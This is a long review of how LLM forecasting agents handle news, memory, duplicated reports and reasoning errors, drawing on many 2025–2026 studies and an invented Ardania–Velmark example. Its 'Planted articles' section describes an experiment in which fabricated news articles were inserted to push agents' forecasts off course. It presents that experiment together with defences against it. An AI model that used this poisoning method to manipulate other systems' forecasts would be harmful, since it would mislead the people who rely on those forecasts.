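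Steadiness is harmful when the notes are wrong. One question was about the Norwegian central bank's interest-rate decision in September 2026, when the bank raised rates. All four models' notes emphasised softer inflation, and their probabilities of a rate rise gradually fell while the market's rose.

Notes can also cause double counting from one date to the next. An agent that raised its forecast because Velmark accepted the draft may, a week later, find another article about the acceptance and raise the forecast again. The dates in the notebook should help prevent this, but only if the agent checks whether an article reports a new event or an old one.

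### Agents that decide when to update

*FutureSim* lets the agent choose when to forecast, whereas in the tests so far a program tells it when. It starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions about world events up to late March 2026, and the agent has to suggest possible answers itself. Each day, the agent can search the latest news and revise any of its forecasts before moving on to the next day, and any forecasts it doesn't revise carry over.

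In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar, so the researchers added instructions encouraging them to update. Even then, Qwen made forecasts on only 37% of the questions.

GPT-5.5 did best, with its most likely answer correct on 24.8% of the questions by the end. This fell to 17.9% when the researchers cut off all news after the first day, so the daily news clearly helped. But the same model got 31.2% right when they asked it each question afresh one day before the answer became known.

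The agent that had followed the news for weeks did worse than one that started at the last moment. It may have anchored to its old forecasts, and managing hundreds of questions may have divided its attention, while the fresh agent could concentrate on one. Starting fresh didn't improve the Brier skill score much, though, which suggests that the fresh agent found the right answer more often but wasn't better at spreading probability over the alternatives.

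A separate experiment tested anchoring more directly. Five agents started with the same poor forecasts, made by Qwen3.6 Plus, and updated them for three months. None got back to a skill score of zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though they saw their negative scores when questions resolved. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen hardly improved.

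Scores rose much faster on the 46 questions where all five agents revised their forecasts than on the rest. Those questions probably had the clearest news, so this doesn't show that more revisions would have improved the other forecasts.

Memory both helped and hurt here too. Agents sometimes treated explanations and lessons from their own old notes as established facts, and became overconfident. Yet all three models the researchers tested without notes did worse. When a search returned only weak or outdated articles, an agent with notes often kept its sensible earlier estimate, while one without them was more likely to hastily accept a plausible story.

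### Are the revisions the right size?

If news justifies raising a forecast from 27% to 45%, an agent that moves only to 36% will, on average, have to rise another 9 points later, and one that jumps to 60% will have to come back down by 15. An agent's revisions therefore tend to continue in the same direction if they are too small and to reverse if they are too large, whereas a good forecaster's next revision is unpredictable.

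In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) used human forecasters as the standard instead. They collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. They had a model forecast each question without the news, then again with it, and compared the change in its forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. They concluded that the models revised their forecasts much too little.

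The researchers also write that the models often moved in the right direction, but their results don't support that very well. The models matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 21% to 35% of cases. The scoring may partly explain this, because the models answered on a scale from 1 to 10 and couldn't express a change of 2 percentage points, while the researchers counted even tiny changes by the crowd. But the models did no better on a second measure, which used the probabilities they assigned to their own words and ignored changes of less than 5 percentage points. When the researchers asked directly for a direction, the best model got 49% right.

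Giving the models all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, didn't help, and the two larger reasoning models matched the crowd's direction slightly less often when they had it. All the models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and saw only a headline and title, so these results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

Studies of tasks other than forecasting show that language models can react too little or too much to new evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B revised its beliefs by about the right amount at first, but by too little as the games went on. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models choosing a series of experiments overreacted to new data.

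A large revision can be a reasonable response to new evidence. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that gave a 98% chance that a price would reach $188 because the price had already been higher that week. The agent cut its forecast to 45% when it learned that only prices after the market's creation counted.

In the memory experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash received the same new evidence in each set-up, but it moved its forecast less than the market when it kept notes and more than the market when it kept nothing. This suggests that the set-up matters as much as the model. A developer who sees an agent underreact should therefore check what it carries over from the previous date before applying a general correction. The market's moves are an imperfect standard for judging underreaction, since traders may be reacting to news that the agent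 never saw.

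## How does fresh news mislead an agent?

News usually improves an agent's forecasts, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models the same 150 questions twice, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets in the prompt.

The questions came from Metaculus and two prediction markets, Polymarket and Manifold, and dated from January to July 2025. The models couldn't search themselves. A program sent the text of each question to a search service and requested articles from before the day the question was posted. The researchers removed any later articles they found. The table shows the percentage of yes-or-no questions that GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly.

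| Category | Four models, no news | Four models, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 47 | 59 | 56 | 60 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | 52 | 56 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | 52 | 56 |

News helped in finance and sports, and hurt in entertainment and technology. Overall it made almost no difference. Of 600 answers, 382 were correct without news and 373 with it. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did at least as well with news in every category, so the harm came entirely from the three older ones. GPT-5 gained only five correct answers in total, which could be chance.

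Each category has 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy in that category by 4 percentage points. The models also did not choose what they read, and Alur and colleagues found that a model's own queries help more than fixed ones.

The paper's Brier scores are harder to trust than its accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right. A right answer scores at most 0.25 if the model's probability is on the same side of 50% as its answer, and a wrong one scores at most 1. The model's average Brier score therefore could not exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, but the paper reports 0.40. Perhaps the scoring program treated some confident Nos as confident Yeses.

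### Recent headlines and base rates

One question, posted on 11 June 2025, was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June. It wasn't. The model put the chance at 34% without news and 54% with it, which raised its Brier score from 0.12 to 0.29. The news snippets were about the index's recent return to 6,000 and banks raising their year-end targets. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias because the model gave recent headlines more weight than the longer history.

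The published reasoning suggests, more specifically, that the model combined a useful fact from the news with a bad estimate it had already made. Without news, the model had no current figure for the index, so it considered several cases. If the index was already at 6,000 or higher, it put the chance at 50–65%. The snippets showed that this was roughly the right case, and the model then put the chance of a 0.8% rise in two days at 45–55%. If the index typically moves by about 1% a day, that chance is a little under 30%. Calculating the chance from past price moves, as AuditForecast does, would have corrected the estimate.

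Many questions have no price history to calculate from, and for those the selection of news matters more. Paleka and colleagues noticed that questions written from news articles are biased towards things that happen, and the same bias affects what an agent reads. Rumours that a minister will resign can produce articles every day for a month, but newspapers don't report every day that the minister is still in office. An agent that searches for news of the resignation will therefore mostly find reasons to expect it.

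Lu and Zhang tested small open models on 500 past questions from ForecastBench, of which only 15% resolved Yes. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of 33% without news and 49% with up to ten articles per question. The articles made it slightly better at telling which events would happen, but its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250 because its probabilities were far too high overall.

Lu and Zhang also tried a prompt that stressed base rates and told the model to discount speculation, along with a stricter limit on the number of articles. The average forecast fell to 39% and the Brier score to 0.184.

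Judging articles separately helped too. The model made one forecast from each article and one without any article, and the program took the median, which scored 0.222. But both versions did worse than the same model without news, and a constant forecast of 15% would have scored 0.127. Larger models may be much less prone to this error.

An agent can also search for what the daily coverage leaves out. In Tao and colleagues' benchmark, a model plans up to four queries for each date, including one to find how often similar events occur and another to find reasons the likely outcome might not happen. Knowing the base rate helps keep an agent from giving vivid headlines too much weight, though an agent can also trust a base rate too much.

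### Talk and action

Another question, posted on 11 April 2025, was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The correct answer was No. According to Karkar and Chopra, the model gave that answer without news, then changed to Yes with 65% confidence after reading headlines from late April and May that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%. They call this rumour overweighting. The headlines described only a possible increase, which wasn't enough to resolve the question as Yes.

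The published trace doesn't match this account. In it, the model's probability of Yes rises from 12% to 42% after it reads the news, but it still answers No. The model doesn't cite any report that a 150% tariff was likely, and headlines from late April would have come after the question's cut-off date.

Some of the rise was reasonable, because the model learned from the snippets that the rate might already be 145%. The Nigerian strike forecast, where a union leader had made a conditional threat, is a clearer example of mistaking talk for action.

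An agent can guard against this error by checking each report against the resolution criteria. A government may consider a tariff, announce it, sign an order and start collecting the money, and usually only one of these steps counts. The agent should note which step the government has reached, then estimate the chance that it reaches the one that counts in time. If a headline is vague, a primary source such as the signed order will usually show how far the government has got.

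The models in this test received only the question's short text and its date, so they had no criteria to check. Without news, the model spent much of its reasoning on whether a special duty on a single Chinese product would count.

### The wrong MATS

The third published case is the question "Will MATS applications open in March?", which resolved Yes. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications for its summer intake around March, and put the probability at 58%. Most of the news snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, a trade fair held in late March. Exhibitors apply for it months ahead, so the model lowered its forecast to 35%. Its Brier score rose from 0.18 to 0.42.

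Karkar and Chopra call this definition drift. Search engines tend to return results for the most prominent meaning of a name, which here was the trucking show.

The model wrote that "applications" might not be the right term for people registering to attend a trade show, but it adjusted its forecast only slightly for the ambiguity. An agent with a search tool could have looked up the academic programme. Resolution criteria that named the programme would probably have prevented the mistake.

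### Same-day news in six languages

The model in the MATS case understood its snippets well enough, but they were about the wrong thing. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found the same problem in chatbots that search for themselves. Between 9 and 22 February 2026, six chatbots were given 2,100 questions, each based on a BBC News article published that day in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian or Turkish. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and offered five possible answers.

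Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. On average, the chatbots were wrong 12% of the time. They had five options to choose from, and in a separate one-day test, removing the options lowered accuracy from 87% to about 71%.

Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

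| Cause | Share of errors |
| --- | --- |
| Found no relevant page, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Preferred its own reasoning to the page | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right page | 3.3% |
| Confused times or used outdated information | 1.8% |
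| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

More than 70% of the errors were therefore failures to find the right page, and only about 3% were plain misreadings. These shares are rough, because all three models agreed on only 55% of the errors.

In one case, the BBC's Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language pages put them at 10–12%. A chatbot that used an English page gave an answer that was defensible in general but wrong for a question based on the Hindi article. The same can happen in forecasting if the resolution criteria name a source, so the agent should read that source rather than another page on the same topic.

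The chatbots answered 79% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely. The BBC also restricts AI companies' access to its pages, so some failures may be due to legal limits rather than poor searching.

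The choice of search service also affects forecasts. In Tao and colleagues' tests, switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst of their four models.

The chatbots also did worse when a question contained a false assumption. Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in some of the English questions, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organisation. Accuracy, which had been between 88% and 96%, fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A forecasting agent writes its own queries, so a wrong assumption early in a run could distort its later searches in the same way.

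Judgment matters much more in forecasting, where no single page contains the answer. In the BBC test, only 23 of the 12,600 answers failed because a chatbot dropped a qualifier, though few questions may have depended on a qualifier. When an agent mistakes talk for action, it may have read the word "proposed" correctly but overestimated how often proposals succeed.

### Corrected reports and confused dates

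The first reports of an event are often incomplete, and later ones correct or replace them. The model in the tariff case read reports that put the US rate on Chinese goods at 54%, 125% or 145%. It called these "conflicting reports" and suspected that they used different definitions. That was true of the 125% figure, which left out an earlier tariff of 20%, but the 54% figure was out of date because the government had raised the rate within days. An agent that treats old and new figures as conflicting will be uncertain about something that is already settled.

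Dates cause similar trouble. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots confused the date of an event with the date of the article about it, and the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it. Tao and colleagues note that some previews carry the date of the event they preview, so an agent could mistake one for a report of the event. For a time-bounded question, this mistake can reverse the answer. If a newspaper describes September's failed truce between Ardania and Velmark in an article dated 15 November, a careless agent might conclude that a new truce has begun within the question's window.

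In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models use event times when reports conflict. In invented scenarios, they changed either which event happened later or the order of the reports in the prompt, keeping the other fixed. They measured how much each change affected how often the model chose a particular answer across the scenarios.

| Model | Effect of event time | Effect of order in the prompt |
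| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 points | 13.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 points | 43.7 points |

GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on event times, while the order of the reports affected Qwen3.5-27B nearly as much as the times did. These scenarios state the times clearly, but a real article may only say "on Tuesday" or give no date for the event.

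For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts before the decision, including the event times, reduced the effect of the order from 42 points to 7. Irrelevant text of similar length reduced it to 16, so the restated facts explain only part of the improvement. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, restating the facts made the order matter more.

As a precaution, the agent should write the date of the event, not of the article, beside every fact in its notes. If the answer depends on that date, the agent should confirm it in a primary source, such as a decree or the official record of a vote.

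### One report in many outlets

After a newspaper corrects an article, copies of the first version may remain on other sites. An agent that finds five of these copies may mistake them for independent confirmation from five newsrooms and count each one as new evidence.

Such copies are common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had text that closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample contained only about 28% of the full collection.

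They also examined 150 of the matched pairs. In 52, both outlets had used the same news-agency story. Another 40 pairs came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 shared other licensed content, and 8 reproduced the same press release. Most of the rest were false matches, such as two pages with the same login notice.

The researchers tested whether models count copies of a report as confirmation by inventing news outlets and 80 false claims about invented people. The models could not know whether a claim was true, and they believed almost none without a report. The table shows the percentage of claims they accepted after reading different sets of reports.

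| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one agency story | Three reports in different words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, clearly treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to their responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most claims after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly to the note. It accepted 64% of claims after one report but none after three copies with the note, and it also rejected true claims when they came with the note. An agent that responded this way would ignore good reporting whenever several newspapers reprinted it.

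Another experiment suggests that repeating text can influence a model more than adding sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two conflicting facts from different sources. Most models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals or social media users. But when the same social media user's information appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's. When it appeared once and was credited to two users, the models still preferred the government's. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

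The most direct remedy is to trace the reports to their origin and give the model only one from each group of copies. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, the share of false claims accepted fell from about 60% to 7%, and the share of true claims fell by 10 points. Tao and colleagues also merge near-duplicates before giving the evidence to a model.

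Software can't detect every case where articles share a source. When journalists rewrite an agency story or a press release, they usually add names and figures. A second test, which looks for new names and details, recognised only 17% of such articles. The agent also has to check the sources each article cites, because three differently worded articles that all cite the same unnamed official have only one source between them.

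Newer models can make some use of information about whether reports share a source if the prompt provides it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models treated reports from one original source differently from reports from separate sources. In their main test, the difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. In another arrangement, with two speakers, it changed GPT-6 Sol's by 42 points. A model's response to shared sources in one situation may therefore not carry over to another.

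Telling an agent to count every source once can backfire. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers described exactly how the reports depended on each other so that they could calculate the correct probability.

In one version, the three reports from a source made their errors independently, so each contained new information. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction and ignored all but the first. This increased the squared distance between their answers and the correct probability by 0.044 on average, which worsens the expected Brier score by the same amount. The instruction worsened Claude Haiku 5.5's answers by 0.030 when the reports were independent and improved them by 0.030 when they were pure copies.

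An agent should therefore merge copies of the same report, but not different reports from one newspaper or agency if each contains new evidence. For example, Reuters might interview Ardania's foreign minister on Monday and obtain the text of the draft agreement on Wednesday. The interview and the text are two pieces of evidence, though they may overlap.

### Planted articles

Someone who wants to influence a forecast could publish false news for an agent to find. Lu and Zhang tested this by adding invented articles to the news collection for their 500 questions. The forecasters used two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Five invented articles per question moved the forecasts by an average of 13 to 22 percentage points more than neutral articles on the same topic did. The Brier score of the most accurate forecaster that read news worsened from 0.18 to 0.37.

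The same articles moved forecasts by about 21 points whether they carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website. But the open models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured official sources when two facts directly contradicted each other, so the effect of the publisher's name may depend on how the program presents the evidence. Lu and Zhang's forecasters read summaries of the articles and could not investigate further. A current agent with search tools could look for the original announcement, but their experiment doesn't test whether it would.

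Judging each article separately reduced the average shift from about 22 points to 13. This doesn't make a false article less convincing by itself, so Lu and Zhang recommend requiring confirmation from sources with independent origins. They also suggest that a forecaster become less certain when its sources disagree. If a claim would decide the question, such as a report of an emergency rate cut, the agent should look for the central bank's own statement before changing its forecast much.

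## Which errors remain when the agent has found the evidence?

An agent can read the right pages, copy the facts into its notes correctly and still give a poor forecast. To find out why, Liptay and colleagues asked expert human forecasters to review 130 of the Claude Opus 4.6 agent's weakest forecasts, including those on the Nigerian strike and the Brazilian bill.

### How the experts reviewed the forecasts

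The researchers chose about 5% of the agent's 1,417 forecasts for their poor Brier scores and about another 5% where the agent did worst relative to their stronger forecaster.

The second group is meant to limit hindsight bias, since almost any failed forecast looks foolish to a reviewer who knows the outcome. If another forecaster gave a better probability without knowing the outcome, the mistake was more likely avoidable. This is only a partial safeguard, because the outcome still determines which forecaster did better. If one says 30% and the other 70%, one of them will look better whatever happens.

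The experts considered most of the 130 forecasts high quality, but found serious reasoning errors in 24 of them. The researchers ran the agent a second time and kept only the errors it made in both runs, so these errors are probably systematic. They sorted the errors into five types but didn't report how common each type is.

### Rejecting the extreme version of an event

The agent sometimes considers only the most dramatic form of an event, correctly explains why that is unlikely, and then gives the whole question the same low probability. In October 2025, it put the chance of a US drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of the year at 15%. Its reasons included Russian-supplied air defences, opposition in Congress and too few troops for an invasion, but these mostly apply to a major attack. On 24 December, the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone, and the question resolved Yes.

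Suppose there is a 3% chance of a major attack, a 7% chance of a limited bombing campaign but no major attack, and a 15% chance of nothing more than a small covert strike. The right forecast for an attack of any kind is then 25%, but an agent that overlooks the covert strike will forecast 10%.

FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes two similar cases. In one, the agent took "direct negotiations" between Israel and Lebanon to mean formal peace talks, and gave a 3% chance that the two governments would announce them. But a US-chaired meeting between their civilian representatives was enough for the question to resolve Yes.

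The agent also gave a 7% chance that UN nuclear inspectors would visit any Iranian facility other than Bushehr in the last quarter of the year. It concentrated on the dispute over the bombed enrichment sites, although about 13 other facilities had not been hit in the June attacks. This case is less clearly a reasoning error, because Iran's foreign ministry didn't confirm the inspections until 10 November.

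### Patterns whose cause has ended

The second type of error is applying a base rate after the conditions behind it have changed. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* gives three examples, also from the Opus 4.6 agent.

The EU had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. The agent put the chance of another amendment between 15 October and the end of the year at 95%, and it gave the same number on a second run. The next amendment came in March 2026.

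September's package was a comprehensive overhaul timed to an external deadline in mid-October. Once it was in place, the EU had no obvious reason to act again soon. The agent had found these facts and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it dismissed the possibility of a long pause because that "contradicts established patterns".

The pattern alone didn't justify 95% either. Amendments came in four of nine months, a monthly rate of 44%. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of an amendment in the two and a half months left would be 1 − 0.56^2.5 = 77%. The regular spacing of two to three months supports a somewhat higher figure, but a three-month gap after the package of 29 September would have ended only two days before the deadline.

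For New York's 2025 mayoral election, the agent put the chance of at least 1.3 million ballots at 25%, because no mayoral election had reached that number since 2001. Turnout was over 2 million. FutureSearch attributes low turnout in earlier years to uncompetitive races and closed primaries that excluded about 1.4 million voters. In 2025, an independent candidate was trying to mobilise those voters, and turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections.

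The third pattern covered only five days, in which Argentina's peso fell 6.5%. The question was whether the peso would fall at least 8% between 15 October and 31 December, and the agent gave this a probability of 85%. It mentioned that an election was six days away and that the incumbent was leading, but not that an incumbent's win often strengthens a currency. The peso rose about 10% the day after the election and ended the period down about 5%.

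FutureSearch says it has seen this error more often than its opposite. That impression comes from examining failures, which can be misleading. If an agent correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, on average one of them won't happen, and only that one will appear in a list of the agent's worst forecasts. A case is better evidence of an error when the agent wrote down a good reason for doubt but hardly used it, as with the EU sanctions.

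### Retreating to a cautious number

In the third type of error, the agent reaches a good estimate and then moves away from it. FutureSearch reports four cases in which the Opus 4.6 agent worked out the right answer and then gave a probability that didn't match its own analysis. It calls such cases rare.

On the invented ceasefire question, an agent might establish that Ardania's parliament votes on 27 November and that a truce can't start until five days after the vote. That rules out nearly every way the question could resolve Yes by the end of the month, so a forecast of about 3% would be reasonable. An agent that answers 20% because wars are unpredictable has made this error.

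Alur and colleagues correct hedging with recalibration, which moves such a forecast in the right direction. But it would also raise the forecast for new EU sanctions from 95% to 99%.

### Motives and promises

The other two types of error concern political and business leaders. The agent may misjudge what they want, as it did with the Brazilian bill, or whether they will do what they say, as in the strike case.

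FutureSearch gives two more examples of misjudged motives. In one, the agent had to forecast whether the US transport department would announce its 2025 road-safety grants by the end of the year. The agent gave a 25% chance, because the department was processing such grants about a tenth as fast as the previous administration had. On 23 December, the department announced $982 million in grants. FutureSearch thinks it was saving them up for one large announcement under Trump's name. That is plausible, but if the grants hadn't come, slow processing would have seemed a good explanation.

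The other example depends less on hindsight. From 1 January 2026, a California law would make it a crime for federal officers to wear masks during operations in the state. The agent gave only a 25% chance that the Justice Department would challenge the law in court before then, reasoning that the government might ignore the law and defend its officers later. But ignoring the law would have left individual officers open to prosecution from the first day. That was a strong reason to sue early, and the department did.

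Trump's dealings with Venezuela show how an agent can misjudge whether a leader will follow through on a decision. On 6 October 2025, he cut off diplomatic contact with Nicolás Maduro's government. The agent then gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year. According to FutureSearch, the agent mentioned Trump's record of abrupt reversals but still took his decision at face value. Trump telephoned Maduro on 21 November, and both men confirmed the call.

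The five types overlap. FutureSearch uses the forecast about Israel and Lebanon as an example of rejecting an extreme version, and also as an example of taking people at their word, because the agent believed a Lebanese politician who said a US initiative had "collapsed".

In several of these cases, the agent had already written down a reason to doubt its forecast:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Reason for doubt in the agent's own text |
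| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US strike inside Venezuela | 15% | Yes | 0.723 | A covert CIA operation was possible |
| Direct talks between Israel and Lebanon | 3% | Yes | 0.941 | A US envoy was pushing for direct talks |
| New EU amendment to Iran sanctions | 95% | No | 0.903 | The last package reduced the need for another |
| Peso falls at least 8% | 85% | No | 0.723 | An election was six days away, with the incumbent leading |
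| Confirmed contact between Trump's and Maduro's governments | 10% | Yes | 0.810 | Trump often reverses his decisions |

More searching would probably not have helped much with these forecasts. The agent needed to ask what each reason implied for the probability.

### An audit of individual factors

AuditForecast records an odds multiplier for every factor, so Cao and colleagues could check each factor separately. They did this for GPT-5.4's forecasts of whether share prices would finish within a given range. After each question resolved, a language model reconstructed what had happened since the forecast and judged the factors against that account.

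The judge found that 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction and 66% had about the right size. When the size was wrong, the agent had overstated it much more often than understated it.

The agent included 74% of the factors that the judge considered important and available at the time. Some of the missing factors, such as signs that a whole industry's shares were moving together, required combining several sources. Others were in the agent's search results, but it didn't use them. One group of forecasts all resolved on the same day, after a broad market rally driven largely by news of a ceasefire involving Iran. The agent's search summaries often mentioned the ceasefire, but only about half of these forecasts included it as a factor.

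These percentages are approximate because the judge was a language model that knew how prices had moved, and it may have approved of any factor that pointed the same way as the price. Leaving out the ceasefire may also have been correct in some cases, if the share price behind the base probability already reflected it. But then many of the forecasts that included it may have counted it twice. The ceasefire may have mattered more for some shares than for others, but the agent probably also treated the same news inconsistently.

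### Too much news or too much history?

These findings seem to contradict each other. Models raised their forecasts for the S&P 500 too far in response to recent headlines, but the Opus agent kept relying on old patterns despite current evidence against them.

The S&P 500 and the peso are both market questions, and in both cases the model seems to have expected a recent move to continue. One example counts as overreacting to news and the other as relying too heavily on history, but the mistake is much the same, so the type of question doesn't explain the difference. In the strike case, both the news (the union leader's threat) and the history (the union's record) pushed the forecast up.

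Newer models may be better at ignoring unhelpful news, as GPT-5 seemed to be in the test that included the S&P 500 question. But more capable models still sometimes extend a trend too far.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave up to 30 models the early part of a data series and asked for a range of forecasts. In one experiment, the data came from simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models saw only the growth phase, as unlabelled numbers. The more capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth was linear and ended in the same kind of crash, the correlation was +0.61.

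The more capable models recognised accelerating growth and extended it further, so their highest estimates were far too high when the growth stopped. They weren't worse at forecasting crashes in general. The same thing happened with 1,339 seasonal measles series from US states between 1928 and 1962, where more capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

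Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. For Covid-19, it raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation it made no difference, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but then continued "But following the trend", and its median estimates were about seven million times too high. With the EU sanctions, it also gave the reason a pattern might end and then made a forecast that didn't account for it.

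These models had no search tools. The problem also mostly disappears on yes/no questions. If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, a model that expects ten thousand and one that expects ten billion can give the same probability. On yes/no questions in a strategy-game test, the more capable models did better. The experiments are therefore more relevant to numerical forecasts than to most time-bounded questions. FutureSearch has since scored newer agents, including Claude Opus 5, on different questions, but the expert review covers only Opus 4.6.

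The form of the evidence is a more promising explanation. In the AuditForecast audit, one model made both errors on the same type of question. It gave too much weight to many of the factors it listed, and no weight to some important news it had found but not listed. A regular schedule, a 24-year ceiling or a public vow is easy to state as a reason, whereas the conditions that might end the pattern are easier to mention in passing and then ignore.

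This explanation fits the cases, but the sources don't test it directly. A researcher could give an agent the same question several times and vary only whether the news that the pattern's cause has ended appears in a headline or deep in an article. If the forecasts differed much, that would show that the way evidence is presented affects the forecast.

### Do different models make the same errors?

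Averaging forecasts from several models helps less if they tend to be wrong about the same questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions without searching. The correlations between the models' errors (forecast minus outcome) ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably learned in training barely changed the correlations.

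If k forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of r, their average is worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, that is 1.2. (Spiro gives 1.3.) On this measure, consulting three models is only slightly better than consulting one.

But the correlation exaggerates how similar the models' judgments are, because every forecaster's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. Suppose many events each have a true chance of 27%, and two forecasters estimate that chance with independent mistakes of about 10 points. Their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.95. When an unlikely event happens, both forecasters have a large error, even though neither has copied the other or shares its flaws.

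Spiro's results give better evidence of a shared flaw. All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts still leaves them about 11 points too high. These are old models without news, so the size of the bias may be quite different for current agents.

The spread of the forecasts is a more direct measure of the benefit of averaging. Liptay and colleagues averaged four agent runs with a mean Brier score of 0.138, and the averaged forecast scored 0.125. The gain of 0.013 implies that the forecasts typically differed from their average by about 12 percentage points. By the formula above, these scores also imply an error correlation of about 0.87, so averaging can help even when errors are highly correlated.

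Copies of one model usually add less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2%). FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that more accurate agents tend to be more consistent, so repeating a run may also help less as agents improve.

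In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts. They used 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and supplied every model with research collected in advance. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. The best combination used two forecasts from the trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

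Grok was only the third most accurate model, but it was the hardest to replace. Without it, the best available combination scored about 1.7 points lower on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two models' forecasts were so similar. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same 113 questions and give no confidence intervals, so a different combination might do best on other questions.

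Averaging two Opus runs would do little to correct the 24 errors in the expert review, because both runs made them. Another model may avoid some of these errors, but the experts reviewed only Opus. If several models agree that the EU will amend its sanctions again, they may all be relying on the same pattern.

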